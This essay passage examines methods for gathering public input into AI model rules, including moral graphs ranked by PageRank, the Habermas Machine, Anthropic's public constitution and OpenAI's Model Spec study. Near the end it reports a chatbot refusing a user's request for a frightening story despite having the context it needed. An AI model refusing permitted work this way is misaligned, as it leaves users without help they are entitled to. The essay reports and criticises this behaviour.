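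To choose the leading values for each context, Klingefjord and colleagues used PageRank, a method developed to rank web pages. Suppose 30 people judge "listen first" wiser than "give the facts", and 10 judge "help her find her own reasons" wiser than "listen first". A count of votes puts "listen first" ahead by 30 to 10. A simple version of PageRank does not use these totals and instead passes 85% of each value's score to the value judged wiser. The scores for "give the facts", "listen first" and "help her find her own reasons" are then in the ratio 1 : 1.85 : 2.57. A value that only a few people have judged can therefore win, but this makes sense only if the people who approved the first step would also approve the next.

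Participants liked the process. 89.1% felt well represented, and 75.2% said they had gained respect for the other participants. When shown their own value next to one that others had judged wiser and one judged less wise, 89% thought its position was fair. Ratings on every relevant question were higher than those from similar samples who had used Polis. These answers are good evidence that people found the interviews worthwhile, but people can be satisfied with a graph that leaves out much of what they know.

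### Does the graph keep what averaging loses?

Klingefjord and colleagues claim that averaging values, or choosing those that diverse groups accept, loses knowledge of which values are useful in which circumstances. Their graph stores more of this knowledge than a list of principles would, because each card describes what to pay attention to and each arrow has a context. Anyone checking the graph can also trace a winning value back to what individual participants said.

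The best evidence for their claim comes from women who had had or considered an abortion. The researchers found 60 conversations with such women, which produced 20 values. The most common, "Informed Autonomy", appeared in about 13 of the conversations (22%). As more participants judged the stories, this value rose towards the top under PageRank, while its position by direct votes slipped slightly. One would expect this if the graph preserved the knowledge of people with relevant experience. However, the result covers only one value on one question, and PageRank might equally have promoted a value unrelated to experience.

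The graph also relies on majorities, since an arrow appears only when most people who judge a story agree with it. Each participant judged three stories, so there were about 1,500 judgements, or at most 15 per arrow on average. Somebody with rare experience can therefore influence the result only if a handful of strangers find the reasoning convincing. The stories make this easier because they explain why a person changed her mind, which a Polis vote does not. But GPT-4 wrote them to make each change look like a gain in wisdom. Klingefjord and colleagues say more work is needed on how far a convincing story can sway people. Researchers could test this by showing other participants an equally persuasive story in which the person changes her mind in the opposite direction.

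Another result raises doubts about how much the cards capture about particular situations. Participants saw cards from their own question mixed with cards from the other two, and marked those that would be wise to use. They chose cards from their own question 38.2% of the time and cards from other questions 38.3%. The researchers see this as evidence that values generalise to new situations. It could also mean that the interviews produced broadly appealing advice, which suited a girl considering an abortion as well as it suited a parent whose son wouldn't do his homework. The software had selected cards similar to each participant's own value, which could have hidden differences between the questions.

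Klingefjord and colleagues had not trained a model on the graph when they published this work. They demonstrated it with a prompted GPT-4 that looked up suitable cards during a conversation with one of the researchers. The graph represents information that a list of principles loses, but the study doesn't show that a chatbot would use this information to give better answers.

### Drafting a statement for a group

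Polis participants vote on one another's wording, so a good idea can fail because its author phrased it badly. The Habermas Machine, which Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues described in the journal *Science* in 2024, writes new wording for the group. Its name refers to the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, whose theory of communicative action inspired it. The system looks for common ground on social and political questions, and a developer could also use it to draft rules for a chatbot. It works as follows:

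1. Each member of a group writes an opinion on a question.
2. A language model drafts several possible statements for the whole group.
3. A reward model predicts how each member would rank the drafts, and the system combines these rankings to choose one.
4. Members criticise the chosen statement, and the system uses their criticisms to write and select a revised version.

The reward model makes a separate prediction for each person, whereas the usual reward model for a chatbot pools everyone's choices. If the hospital cleaner wrote about the canal path, a draft could say that the nearest flat is not always best for people who travel at night, even if nobody had proposed that sentence. But the prediction might be wrong for someone with unusual views, as the predictions of the Columbia digital twins often were. The cleaner can correct a wrong prediction in her criticism, provided the next draft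 takes it into account.

*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports that more than 56% of participants in the experiments preferred the system's statements to those of human mediators. The statements also incorporated dissenting views instead of appealing only to the majority. The preference for the system's statements was moderate, and people may prefer a statement because it is fluent. Researchers could measure what the statements preserved by asking each member to mark the most important points in her opinion and then checking which of them appear in the final statement.

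The system also has limits that better drafting would not remove. *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) observes that the Habermas Machine looks for agreement among people who are already informed and doesn't inform them itself. If nobody in the group has worked nights, the system has no participant's opinion about night-time journeys to include. *Habermolt* (2026) adds that people still have to read, write and return as the discussion develops, so their attention limits how many can take part. The paper considers having AI representatives deliberate for them, but each representative would again know only part of what the person knows.

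Critics also question the goal of consensus. Volpe argues that designing a discussion to produce agreement may conflict with people's freedom to reason together, and that Habermas himself did not make consensus its goal. Palomo Hernández points out that the designers' choices of target, training data and voting method all contain assumptions about what a discussion is for. These objections matter for local knowledge because the easiest way to gain agreement may be to remove an inconvenient detail, leaving a statement such as "housing should be safe" that everyone would accept but that would do little to help the cleaner.

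*Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) describes a partial remedy. A system like this could separate what a group agrees on from what it still disputes, and leave the dispute to a vote or negotiation. A developer would then know that night workers still objected, which Polis's list of successful statements would not show.

| | What people provide | How the method combines it | What it keeps | What it can lose |
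|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Collective Constitutional AI** | Statements and votes | Selects statements with support in both opinion groups | Ideas that both groups recognise | Reasons, exceptions and strength of feeling |
| **Moral graph** | Accounts of personal choices, and judgements of stories | Majorities create the links, and PageRank ranks the values | Reasons, with the contexts they apply to | Experience that a story doesn't convey to others |
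| **Habermas Machine** | Opinions and criticisms | Chooses the draft that the group should rank highest | Reasons that fit into a joint statement | Details that stand in the way of agreement |

### What developers have asked and changed

Anthropic's exercise had a small effect on a publicly released model. When the company launched Claude 3 in March 2024, it added a principle about people with disabilities to the model's constitution and credited the public process. This was the clearest change, and the company's own list had not specifically covered the subject.

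OpenAI has since tried a different approach with its Model Spec, a public document describing how its models should behave. *Sharing the latest Model Spec* reported in February 2025 that the company was running pilot studies with around 1,000 people. *Collective alignment* (August 2025) describes a study of about 1,000 people in 19 countries. Each person ranked four possible answers to each of 5 to 20 chatbot requests and explained the rankings, without proposing or reading any rules.

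Ranking answers, like the comparisons that train reward models, lets people express some preferences they could not have written as rules. It also shows them what a rule would mean in practice, which might have prevented the problem with scary stories. But OpenAI chose the requests, and participants had to be able to read English, so the study could reveal little about situations that neither the company nor these participants knew.

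OpenAI then had a language model rank the same answers by applying the Model Spec. The model agreed with participants about 80% of the time. Disagreements were concentrated in political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. OpenAI notes that the model's earlier training had included data on human preferences, so the model may have agreed with people even where the Model Spec was unclear.

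The researchers looked for rule changes that would reduce the disagreements. In one method a language model proposed and tested the changes, and in the other a researcher read the responses and proposed them. In one conversation, the researcher saw that participants would want the chatbot to respond to an indirect sign of suicidal intent, which the automated method missed. But a researcher can't read a million people's answers this closely.

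After an internal review, OpenAI adopted some proposals, postponed some and rejected others. It did not ask participants whether the final proposals expressed what they had meant. Critics of participation would recognise this pattern, in which a company consults people but makes the decision itself. OpenAI had some reason for caution, since the study recorded individuals' preferences on specific requests, and participants did not necessarily consider wider effects such as large-scale political persuasion. One adopted change allows political content written for a broad or unspecified audience, according to LLMBase's *OpenAI collective alignment Model Spec update*, a secondary summary.

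In a later description of the data, OpenAI explains that participants ranked the answers to a request, then rated six criteria that an answer could meet from −10 to 10. Positive ratings were for things the chatbot should do and negative ratings for things it should avoid, with numbers further from zero showing that the participant cared more. Participants could add their own criteria, but nobody else saw or rated them. A night worker could therefore give 10 to asking about the journey home, but OpenAI would not learn whether day workers agreed. In Polis, other participants vote on a new statement, but their votes do not show how much they care. A developer could combine the two methods by letting people rate one another's additions on OpenAI's scale.

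OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, published in March 2026, says the company is still investing in such exercises. As of November 2025, many other developers had not published detailed rules that the public could try to change. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Behavior Specification Transparency*, from that month, listed no detailed specification for models from Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba.

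### Whether a general rule can carry local knowledge

A rule that named the canal path would go out of date once the city made the path safe, and a chatbot would need millions of rules like it. A general principle such as "be helpful" lasts longer and covers every search for a flat, but it doesn't include the fact that the path is dangerous. *C3AI* cites research in which a few general principles were enough to make models relatively harmless, while specific principles gave finer control over their behaviour. Even specific principles describe types of situation, so somebody still has to supply the facts when the chatbot applies them.

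But a short rule can make the chatbot ask for those facts. The public constitution includes a principle that favours asking for clarification when a question is unclear. When a user remarked that the weather was "squirbly", the public model asked what the word meant, while the standard model only said that it had no definition for it. This principle would not help the cleaner much, because "find me a flat near the hospital" seems clear. A more useful rule would be "before recommending a home, ask when and how the person travels". Night workers are the most likely to think of this rule, and others could accept it without sharing their experience. Such rules are also easier to write for a housing assistant than for a general chatbot, which is an advantage of the standards tied to social roles that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues recommend.

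Knowledge that people can't put into words is harder to include. OpenAI's rankings may contain some of it, but it can be lost when a researcher turns the rankings into a written rule. Developers could keep the ranked examples alongside the rules, much as courts consult earlier cases as well as statutes. Huang and colleagues suggest asking participants to judge a model's behaviour in particular cases. A chatbot would still have to match each new case to an earlier one, and two different cases may look alike to anyone who doesn't know the neighbourhood.

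The chatbot must also be free to act on what a user tells it. The user who wanted a frightening story had given the public model all the local knowledge it needed, but it still refused. OpenAI's Model Spec deals with such conflicts by ranking instructions. According to the Future of Life Institute's summary, OpenAI's fixed rules come first, then the instructions of the developer who builds a product on the model, then the user's, and then default guidelines. A user's request for a ghost story would therefore override a guideline against being scary. The cleaner could likewise override a default preference for the nearest flat by mentioning the path, unless the housing office, as the developer, had instructed the chatbot to recommend the nearest flat to everyone.
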